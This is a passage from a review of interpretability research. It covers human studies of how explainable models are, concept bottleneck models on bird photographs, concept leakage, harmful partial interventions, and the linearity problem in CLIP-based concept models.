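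*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut by inventing both the data and the AI. The 200 participants looked at time series with a highlight meant to mark the part that determined the AI's answer. They practised on 20 cases with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers on 20 more. Even when the highlights were entirely correct, only some participants did well above chance. Some participants made accurate predictions but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using, so they could anticipate its output without understanding its rule.

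In the second task of the student survey, people who used the forest without SHAP saw the features shaded by importance, so they could pick the darkest row without knowing anything else about the model. People who used the tree also had its diagram to interpret, and Bell and colleagues report that many chose the feature at the root, or one at the bottom, even though the overview showed otherwise. A feature's importance usually depends on all the splits that use it, so one that appears many times lower down can matter more than the one at the root, though the root is a reasonable guess because every case passes through it. We would expect this mistake from Räz's observation that people grasp trees from the top down. It counts against tree diagrams as a way to show importance, but it is only weak evidence about whether people can follow a case from the root to its prediction.

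The confusion ratings are also hard to interpret, because people who can't see how a model works have less to be confused about. In the student survey, 53% of those who used the linear regression found it confusing, compared with 20% of those who used the forest without SHAP.

Bell and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They define explainability as how well someone can predict and understand a model's output, and argue that users can know what a system does without knowing how it works, just as people use televisions without knowing how the picture forms. They suggest that extra information overloads some users. They concede that the second task mixed up a question about one case with one about the whole model, that participants had nothing at stake, and that two problems are too few to generalize from. They do not recommend black boxes for every use.

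The television comparison works for someone who only needs the output, but less well for an assessor who has to justify a tax bill. Bell and colleagues themselves write that officials must understand these systems well enough to take responsibility for the decisions.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports a different result on how well people predict a model's output, from a much larger set of experiments. Its 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions and differed only in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible. People were better at predicting the output of a visible model with few features. This comparison is cleaner than one between a tree and a forest, and it supports using the number of features as a proxy for interpretability. But seeing the workings did not make people more willing to follow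 the model when it was right, and it made them worse at noticing when it was badly wrong. A simple form also does not guarantee that people can predict a model's output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports that participants predicted the outputs of a linear text classifier only slightly better than chance, and that explanations did not help, even though participants could edit the texts and watch the predictions change.

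### Asking people which models look clear

Researchers can also ask people for their impressions. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) tested the kind of chart that DARPA had based on opinion. They trained five kinds of model to detect heart disease from 13 features and brain tumours from scans. They showed medical students a picture of how each model reached particular predictions and asked for a rating from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). The heart survey had 100 participants and the brain survey had 101. One of the models was a support vector machine (SVM), which compares each case with selected training cases.

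| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| SVM | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

Herm and colleagues found three groups instead of a smooth curve: the two tree-based models at the top, linear regression and the SVM in the middle, and the neural network at the bottom. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) had similarly found, using four datasets, that the trade-off was less gradual than people assume and varied with the situation.

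The high rating for random forests is probably an artefact. Each forest had 100 trees, and Herm and colleagues suggest that people rated it about as highly as a single tree because they did not see all the trees. The linear regression was also a weak competitor. It was right on 44.5% of the brain scans, while always answering "no tumour" would have been right on 55%. The ratings are first impressions, and the study did not test whether anyone understood the models.

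*Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe, 2024) proposes an interpretability scale that needs no participants. The scale ranks families of models by how interpretable researchers consider them in published work, then ranks the models within each family by their number of parameters. The paper uses the scale to compare models that predict daily bicycle traffic in four cities. Among the interpretable families, less interpretable models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Among the black-box models, the correlation was −0.05, or 0.20 for tuned models alone.

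The scale improves on Breiman's grades because it separates a small tree from a large one. But it sorts models by family first, so a tree with thousands of end points still ranks as more interpretable than a tiny model from a lower-ranked family. Adding a model also shifts the ranks of others, so ranks from two studies are not comparable. Obster and colleagues argue that the link with accuracy helps validate the scale. That reasoning is circular if the aim is to find out whether interpretability and accuracy trade off, because it uses the trade-off as evidence that the scale is right.

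### Do readable concepts improve decisions?

Understanding a model matters most if it leads to better decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, directly tested whether it does for concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which predict named concepts first and then the label. Furby (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had found some benefit from letting people correct the concepts, but Bogani and colleagues point out that Furby's main experiment had only 13 people per group and no group that worked without AI.

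The researchers ran two larger experiments. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart in photographs. Each experiment used a concept bottleneck model with six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the sparrows. Everyone judged ten items and received no feedback. The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw no AI output, one saw only the predicted label, one saw the label and the concepts, and one could also switch the concepts on and off to see how the prediction changed.

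The three groups with AI all used the same model, which was right on eight of their ten items. This design keeps the model's accuracy fixed, so a difference between those groups shows the value of seeing or changing the concepts. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
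| Label and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, people did better with each of the three kinds of support than they did alone. For the sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone. But the overall difference between concepts and the label alone was not significant in either experiment. Someone who always accepted the model's label would have been right 80% of the time, so the best groups were only about three percentage points more accurate than the model.

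Concepts helped more when the model misclassified an email. In those cases, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. In the sparrow experiment, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right, which is how designers intend CBMs to work. They were right on 88% of the items where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. Changing concepts brought no such gain on the emails, where concepts are more a matter of opinion.

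About a third of the people who could adjust the concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which is barely significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). This comparison is weak because it drops the less active people from one group but keeps similar people in the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that dropping the same kind of people from the email experiment brought no comparable improvement. That makes motivation less likely to be the whole explanation, though it might matter more on an unfamiliar task.

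The sparrow experiment also lost 38% of its participants, mostly because they failed attention checks, and the group without AI lost the most. If the people who remained in that group were unusually attentive, the AI helped more than the study measured. The email and sparrow tasks each had only two labels, and the researchers limited the model to six concepts to keep it manageable, so the results may not apply to a CBM with dozens of concepts and hundreds of labels.

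### How a human score changes the front

Measuring interpretability with a human score instead of model size can remove models from the front. Suppose the hospital tests its six models on doctors, who predict the outputs of A, B and C equally well, find D and E somewhat harder, and find F hardest. C now dominates A and B, because it is just as clear and makes fewer errors, and E dominates D. Only C, E and F remain on the front. A and B were on the earlier front because they use two and four features, while C uses five. The doctors' results would show that using fewer than five features doesn't make a model's output easier to predict.

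Human ratings can also separate models of the same size. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. The researchers then compared classifiers that used the five most predictive features with classifiers that used the five best-understood features among the ten most predictive. These models are the same size, but if the first kind is more accurate and the second more understandable, both can be on the front. Rossberg and colleagues report that the classifiers were still accurate when they used the more understandable features. The ratings measure how well people think they understand the inputs, which is only part of understanding a model.

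The order of the models can change too. If we count parts in the heart disease study, linear regression is on the front because it is the smallest model, and the random forest is about a hundred times the size of the decision tree. With the students' ratings, the tree and the forest both dominate linear regression, and the forest is only one rating point below the tree. The front then contains the tree, the forest, the SVM and the neural network. On the brain scans, it contains only the forest and the network, because the forest has the same rating as the tree and is more accurate.

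Those two-member and four-member fronts also depend on what people are shown. Herm and colleagues ran a second survey in which 98 medical students rated the same brain-scan network with different explanations. Its median rating was 2 without an explanation, as before, and 6 with a highlight over the areas that mattered for a particular prediction. With that rating and 89.5% accuracy, the highlighted network would dominate all five models in the first survey, reducing the front to a single point. Yet the highlight would not help anyone follow the network's calculations, and it might not be accurate, because the survey measured which explanations people preferred, not whether they described the network correctly.

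## Concept bottleneck models on bird photographs

Researchers who build concept bottleneck models (CBMs) usually score interpretability by concept accuracy, which is how often the predicted concepts match human labels, rather than by asking users. They plot concept accuracy against accuracy on the final task, most often on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found CUB in 72 of 123 papers on concept models since 2020. The next most common dataset appeared in 22.

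### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote the model as f(g(x)), where x is the image, g is the stage that predicts the concepts and f is the stage that predicts the label. They trained the stages in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to predict the species from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to predict the species from g's predictions.
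- Joint training fits both stages at once by minimizing L_task + λ(L₁ + … + L_k), where L_task is the loss on the species, L₁ to L_k are the losses on the k concepts, and λ is the weight on the concepts.

Joint training is the weighted-sum method with concept error in place of model size. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network that ignores the concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it becomes the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for CUB. Because the formula adds up the losses for 112 concepts, the average concept loss has a weight of 1.12, against 1 for the species loss.

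According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to predict worse, because f is trained on true concept labels and then used on noisy predicted ones. Sequential training removes that mismatch. Joint training also lets the species loss reshape the concept scores.

The table gives error rates on CUB. The standard network's concept error comes from a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the concepts from the network's internal activations.

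| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The joint model dominates the other two CBMs, so the front consists of the joint model and the standard network. Koh and colleagues wrote that they observed no trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy, although they acknowledged some on CUB in the caption of their plot. The joint model was 2.4 points less accurate than the standard network at identifying species, and the other two CBMs were each more than 6 points less accurate. On their other task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the joint and sequential models were slightly more accurate than the standard network.

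These error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers kept using the dataset, Koh and colleagues' method of processing its labels, and both axes.

### How concept accuracy became the interpretability axis

Koh and colleagues valued CBMs mainly because people could intervene on them. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact can correct that score, and f then recomputes the grade. When the researchers simulated an expert correcting some of the model's concept mistakes, accuracy rose well above that of a standard network. Such corrections make sense only if each score measures the concept it is named after. The researchers proposed checking this by measuring concept accuracy on held-out images, but warned in a footnote that a model could pass by relying on a spurious pattern in the data.

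Concept accuracy can be measured without human participants, using labels already in the dataset. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists it as one of three standard measures, along with task accuracy and how much predictions improve when someone supplies the true concepts.

One of Koh and colleagues' baselines exposes a weakness in this axis. It is a multitask network that predicts both the species and the concepts from the same features. Its species prediction doesn't pass through the concepts, so correcting a concept wouldn't change the predicted species. Yet it had the lowest species error of all, 16.2%, and would dominate every model in the table if its concept predictions were as good as the joint model's.

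### What the bird labels record

In October 2026, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues examined the labels behind these scores in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. When the dataset was built, one online worker per photograph marked which of 312 attributes the bird had. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 and replaced the individual judgements with a majority vote for each species. If workers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow is labelled as having them.

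The class-level labels agree with the per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises to 84% when only annotations the workers were sure of are counted. The labels and annotations disagree for several reasons. A bird's legs may be hidden in the photograph, though the class-level label still gives their colour. Males and females of a species may look different, and the vote keeps only the more common appearance. The workers also made mistakes, such as describing the tail of a bird when only its head was in the picture.

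A detector that matched the worker on every photograph would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels, while the CBMs of 2020 scored about 97%. A model can reach 100% by recognizing the species and looking up its attributes, without checking any of them in the image. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only if it predicts typical attributes from cues to the species. This is slightly too strong, because a detector could also beat 82% by being right where the worker was wrong, although it could not detect the colour of a leg that is hidden in the photograph.

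Saralajew and colleagues tested how well species can be identified from the concepts alone by giving three kinds of classifier the true per-image annotations and no image. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Published CBMs often exceed 70% accuracy.

The 37.5% is a reference point rather than a strict upper bound. Annotation errors make the species harder to identify, and a yes-or-no label can't record how hooked a beak is, which an image model could legitimately use. A classifier might also do better with more training data, since there are only about 24 photographs per species. Still, these limitations would need to have a very large effect to explain the whole gap, so Saralajew and colleagues looked for other sources of accuracy.

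### Measuring leakage

Leakage, the extra information in a concept score, comes in two forms. Espinosa Zarlenga defines them using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Here, Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the label.

- Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), meaning that the representation reveals more about the label than the true concept does.
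- Inter-concept leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for another concept j, meaning that the representation reveals more about that other concept than the true value does.

Suppose four bird species are equally common:

| Species | Red wings | Hooked beak | Predicted score for red wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0.85 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.15 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.05 |

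Identifying one of four species takes 2 bits of information. Knowing whether a bird has red wings narrows the choice to two species, which provides 1 bit. The score identifies the species exactly, which provides all 2 bits, so task leakage is 1 bit. The true wing colour gives no information about the beak, but the beak can be determined exactly from the score, so inter-concept leakage is also 1 bit. Concept accuracy is 100%, because every score is on the correct side of 0.5.

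Joint training makes leakage likely because leakage lowers the species loss. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested this on the knee x-rays with CBMs that had only one concept each. The joint model predicted the grade far better than a predictor given the concept's true value, so its concept score must have carried information beyond the concept. The independent and sequential models did about as well as that predictor.

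Leakage can also occur without joint training. In an artificial task from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), every case had exactly one of three concepts, so the true concepts could distinguish only three groups. The predicted scores varied within each group, and the second stage of a sequential model used those scores to reach 95.9% accuracy.

Rounding each score to yes or no before passing it on would remedy this in the four-species example, but not on CUB with class-level labels. Each species in CUB then has its own list of 112 attributes, so even a perfectly rounded list can identify the species. What counts as leakage therefore also depends on which labels are treated as true. Together, the class-level concepts already contain everything about the species, so nothing is left to leak, while the per-image annotations leave out a great deal that could.

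### What the displayed scores can explain

Saralajew and colleagues used linear probes to test whether a model's concept scores account for its predictions. They froze a trained model and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores alone. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, it probably relies on information that isn't in the scores.

They tested a joint CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM), a popular successor that represents each concept by a vector of numbers, here 16. The CEM computes a score for the user from the vectors, but its second stage receives the vectors themselves. The table gives species accuracy:

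| Model and training labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With per-image labels, the CEM is 15 points more accurate than the probe trained on its scores. A weak probe can't explain this gap, because the same kind of probe reached 68.6% on the vectors. The vectors therefore contain information about the species that a user can't see in the scores. The CBM's gaps are smaller, perhaps only because its second stage was trained together with the first, while the probe was trained afterwards.

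Rounding lowers the accuracy of the models with class-level labels by less than one point, as expected if the pattern of yes and no answers identifies the species. The probes also can't show whether a score for "red wings" was based on the wings in the photograph. A CBM could have no gap and still predict every concept from the shape of the head.

### Where the species information enters

Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that let information about the species into the scores themselves:

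- **Receptive field.** A standard network computes each score from most or all of the image, so a score for wing colour can depend on the beak or the background.
- **Shared features.** If all concepts use the same internal features, training favours features that help with many concepts at once, and several scores may rise together when only one concept is present.
- **Vector length.** A standard score multiplies the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. A long feature vector can push many scores to an extreme at once, however well it matches each concept.
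- **Task supervision.** In joint training, the species loss pushes the scores towards whatever separates the species.

They then built a series of models that varied three of these choices and measured vector length in a separate experiment. To limit the receptive field, they used BagNet, a network that computes features from small square patches. Each concept's score is the highest that any patch produces. The largest patches were 33 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224, or about 2% of its area. The models below all have separate features for each concept:

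| Features from | Trained on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of a probe on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Concepts | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patches | Concepts | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 33-pixel patches | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| 17-pixel patches | Concepts | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patches | Concepts | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the features to 33-pixel patches lowers the recoverable species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% achievable with the true annotations. Adding the species loss raises the recoverable accuracy to 55% but lowers concept accuracy by 20 points.

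The whole-image model dominates every other model in the table on the usual two axes, concept accuracy and species accuracy, so it would be the only point on the Pareto front. Its concept scores also contain the most information about the species. Class-level concept labels reward a model for recognizing the species, so both accuracies can rise together even if the scores become less faithful to the concepts they are named after.

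Leakage may not explain all of the 29-point fall. Saralajew and colleagues point out that BagNet differs from the whole-image network in more than its field of view. Some concepts, such as body shape or a pattern across several parts, also need more than a small patch, which may partly explain why concept accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4%. When they trained the 33-pixel model on per-image labels, a probe recovered only 25%, so the results described as "close to 37.5%" vary widely.

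Vector length had a large effect in the separate experiment on a standard CBM. The product of the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths lowered species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, which shows that the lengths carried much of the information but leaves the model too inaccurate for practical use.

### Do the scores depend on the right part of the bird?

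Because each patch-based score comes from one patch, Saralajew and colleagues could check where that patch was. With class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, the patch lay near the correct part for 80% of head and beak concepts, but only 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model was mostly using the head to predict concepts about the rest of the bird, which works because the head is a good guide to the species and the species determines the labels. With per-image labels, the shares were 59% for the head, 46% for the body and 8% for the tail.

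Occlusion tests can also be applied to models that use the whole image. The researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and compared the drop in the concept's score with the drop from blurring a random area. In the patch-based model, blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for a random area. In the CEM, the score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017. Yet blurring the part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19% of cases, so a user could see the predicted species change with almost no change in the concept's score.

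The audit didn't test interventions, but its results suggest why they might go wrong. In the sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues, people corrected concepts by looking at the bird. If a wing-colour score actually tracks the head, the second stage has learned to treat that score as general evidence about the species, and a correction based on the wing carries different information from the scores it learned from.

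They also question simulated corrections that use class-level labels, because such a simulation can supply the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden, which no user could do from the photograph. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this by using the per-image annotations for 25 of the CUB species. Correcting up to 10 of the 312 concepts raised a CBM's accuracy only from 39.6% to 42.5%. Correcting all 312, which few people would do to identify one bird, raised it to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run.

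### A leakage score that misleads

Researchers have proposed single scores for leakage, which could replace concept accuracy on the interpretability axis. Skirzyński and colleagues tested two of these scores on an artificial task whose true rule they knew, classifying pictures of robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from body parts such as the mouth, ears and feet. The models' concepts covered only six of the ten foot shapes in the test set, which imitates a real project whose designers have overlooked some concepts.

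The task score averages task leakage over all concepts, and the inter-concept score averages inter-concept leakage over all pairs of concepts. The researchers also replaced some of each model's scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers. This adds no new information, so any fall in accuracy shows how much the model relied on details that the answers leave out.

| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change in accuracy with own answers |
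|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

(ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution, and ECBM, the energy-based version, learns to predict concepts and labels together. The leakage scores come from one run and the accuracy changes from ten.)

ECBM looks almost free of leakage, since its task leakage score is about 30 times lower than the CBM's. But its concept scores can be free of leakage because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image without using them. The standard CBM has a higher leakage score, yet it loses no accuracy when its own answers replace its concept scores. A front with leakage on one axis would therefore favor models that ignore their concepts. Koh and colleagues' multitask network poses the same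 problem for concept accuracy.

Skirzyński and colleagues trained a second CBM on the 25 CUB species with concept labels from CLIP, a pretrained program that matches images with text. Correcting all its concepts lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. Testing a model with its own answers also helps to explain this drop. On the robots, models with automatically labelled concepts also lost accuracy when corrected, and most lost about as much when they received their own answers. The main problem was therefore that any intervention, right or wrong, erased the leaked information that the models relied on.

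### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argued in June 2026 that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Concept sets usually leave out something needed to predict the label. For example, nobody can reliably recognize reptiles from a list that doesn't mention scales. A model restricted to such a list has to be inaccurate, so an accurate one must get the missing information elsewhere.

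He calls leakage benign if the model's representation splits into a part that changes when someone corrects a concept and a remainder, R, that doesn't, and if the split satisfies sufficiency and localization. Sufficiency requires I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), which means that the remainder contains everything the image X reveals about the label Y beyond the concepts C. Localization requires the part that changes to contain the information that each concept adds about the label. To encourage this, he adds an intervention loss to training, which is the model's task error after all its concepts are set to their true values.

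He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model was an independent CBM, which has little leakage. The other was a hybrid CBM trained with a heavy weight on the intervention loss. The hybrid's second stage also receives 500 unlabelled numbers from the image (a side channel).

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
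| Shared top-five inputs | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The last row shows how many of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species two models share, on average. Two independent CBMs from different random starts shared 4.45, and the hybrid shared 4.31 with an independent CBM. A hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01. Correcting the hybrid's concepts raised its accuracy further only when it was trained with that loss.

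Espinosa Zarlenga also applied the loss to an ordinary network trained without a concept loss. He assigned 22 of its internal units to the concepts and set them to the true values during training. The units learned to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them improved the network's predictions, so leakage evidently doesn't rule out useful interventions.

He concludes that no one can test whether leakage makes a model less interpretable until someone defines "interpretable". If the 22 concepts explain both models' predictions equally well, he sees no reason to prefer the less accurate model.

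This is persuasive for a user who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but less so for someone who wants to follow how the model reached its answer. The hybrid is 26 points more accurate than the independent CBM, and the 500 unlabelled numbers are the obvious source of the gain. The overlap in the top five inputs doesn't show how much those numbers contribute together, since 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The concept AUCs also rely on class-level labels, which a model can predict by recognizing the species.

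The two sides partly agree, since Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign. They ask researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. They also recommend reporting the accuracy of a probe on the concept scores alongside the model's own accuracy. For a Pareto front, the probe's accuracy would show how much of the model's performance a reader could trace through the displayed concepts.

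### Corrections that make predictions worse

The intervention loss covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, but in practice users correct a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied these partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, and its results qualify his earlier argument.

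Suppose a model usually fails to detect an albatross's hooked beak. Its second stage may learn to predict "albatross" from "no hooked beak" combined with signs of a large white seabird in the side channel. If a user then corrects the beak value to "hooked", the second stage receives a combination that was rare in training and may switch to the wrong species.

Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the resulting increase in the model's average loss. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof relies on constructed examples, so it shows that the two conditions do not limit the harm, but it does not show how often corrections are harmful.

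To find out, they trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts, using per-image labels. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss at some point rose above its value before any correction.

They then added a monotonic loss, which penalizes the model during training whenever correcting one more concept increases its error. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. An order counts as harmful if the loss rises at all, so the 51.4% figure overstates the harm. The random orders may also differ from the order an expert would choose, since a birdwatcher would probably start with the most informative features.

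| Training | Species accuracy | Concept error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither extra loss | 77.9% | 0.141 |
| Intervention loss | 78.2% | 0.156 |
| Both extra losses | 78.1% | 0.146 |

All three versions are on the Pareto front for species accuracy and concept error. The version with neither extra loss has the lowest concept error, so it is the most interpretable of the three by that measure, but its average loss increases when all its concepts are corrected to their true values.

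## Concept models built on pretrained encoders

CUB is unusual in having human labels for hundreds of attributes. Most datasets have no such labels, so many recent concept models take their concept scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which matches images with text. Designers can then use as many concepts as they like. But without human labels, concept accuracy is hard to measure, and researchers have mostly judged these models by their accuracy on the final task.

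### Scores from a vision-language model

CLIP, the most widely used vision-language model, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. CLIP's developers trained the two encoders together on images and their captions, so that a photograph and a matching text get embeddings that point in similar directions. The score for concept i is the cosine of the angle between the two:

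sᵢ = cos(V, Tᵢ),

where V is the embedding of the image and Tᵢ is the embedding of a phrase such as "a hooked beak". A linear classifier then predicts the label from the scores.

The phrases usually come from a large language model. For example, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class in a photo in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. Some designs use CLIP's scores directly. Others, such as the label-free CBM (LF-CBM) of 2023, freeze a different image encoder and train a linear layer to reproduce CLIP's scores from that encoder's embedding.

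These scores can be poor measures of the concepts they are named after. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) compared CLIP's scores for CUB's 312 attributes with the human annotations of each photograph. For two sizes of CLIP, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. A linear layer trained on the human annotations reached 0.88 and 0.86 from the same image embeddings. Yet in Yan and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier identified the species of 52.6% of the birds from CLIP's scores for the 312 attributes, compared with 47.4% from the human labels. The scores evidently contain a lot of information about a bird's species but little about whether the bird in the photograph has a given attribute, such as a hooked beak.

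### The linearity problem

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested a model that followed the linear design of LF-CBM on ImageNet100, a set of photographs from 100 classes. They replaced the concepts with either random strings, such as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud", or words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. The model's accuracy was above 85% in both cases.

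They call the cause the linearity problem. The concept layer multiplies the image's embedding z by a matrix W_c to get the concept scores, and the classifier multiplies those scores by another matrix, W_f, giving W_f W_c z. Because W_f W_c is itself a single matrix, the whole model is equivalent to a linear probe, which is one linear classifier applied to the embedding.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and a linear probe scores "sparrow" as 3z₁ − z₂. Suppose the concept layer computes

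- yeoxs = z₁ + z₂
- mdacdbud = z₁ − z₂

The classifier can then score "sparrow" as yeoxs + 2 × mdacdbud, which equals 3z₁ − z₂. The model makes the same predictions as the probe, but its explanation is that the bird scores high on "mdacdbud", a nonsense word.

This would fail if the model had only one of the two concepts, or if the classifier could give a weight to only one of them. In general, a linear concept model can match every unrestricted linear probe only if the concept layer keeps every dimension of the embedding and the classifier is not forced to be sparse. Keeping every dimension requires at least as many concepts as the embedding has numbers, and enough of them must point in independent directions. (One particular probe may need fewer. With 100 classes, 100 concepts are enough if they happen to measure exactly what the probe measures for each class, but such concepts would just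 be the classes under other names.)

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how the loss shrinks as random concepts accumulate. They drew the entries of W_c from a normal distribution and asked how closely a linear classifier on k random concepts can approximate a given linear classifier on a d-dimensional embedding. The expected squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

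where w is the weight vector of the original classifier and λ_max measures how widely the embeddings vary. Half as many concepts as dimensions therefore halves the bound, and an equal number removes the error entirely.

The bound fits what Yan and colleagues had found a year earlier on CUB, using a version of CLIP with 512-dimensional embeddings. With 512 concepts, phrases of one to five random English words did as well as GPT-3's attributes. With 256 they did nearly as well, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply. Phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings" did better than random words when there were few concepts but worse when there were many, probably because their embeddings point in similar directions and so preserve less of the image.

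*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an encoder's embeddings vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts allow an exact reconstruction, even when the embeddings have more than m dimensions. Neural networks' embeddings often vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, at least approximately.

Tapli and colleagues go too far in calling the concept layer of linear models mathematically redundant. Most models in use, including their own, penalise the classifier's weights, which favours solutions with few concepts. Their linear model reached 88.0% on ImageNet100 with sensible concepts, compared with 91.3% for an unrestricted probe. But its accuracy with nonsense concepts shows that the penalty was far too weak to make the choice of concepts matter.

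### A non-linear concept layer

CBM-Suite, Tapli and colleagues' set of methods, puts a non-linear step inside the concept layer so that the model no longer reduces to a single matrix. The layer multiplies the embedding by one matrix, replaces every negative number in the result with zero (a function called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix to get the concept scores.

With this change, replacing sensible concepts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts matters much more than before. But the model still reached roughly 60% accuracy with concepts unrelated to the photographs, compared with 1% for guessing. ReLU prevents an exact collapse into a linear probe, but the concept scores can still carry information that their names don't describe.

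It also costs accuracy, which fell from 88.0% to 82.3% with sensible concepts. To recover some of the loss, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They train a linear probe on the embeddings as a teacher and then train the concept model's classifier to minimize

α × (error on the true labels + penalty on the weights) + β × (disagreement with the teacher),

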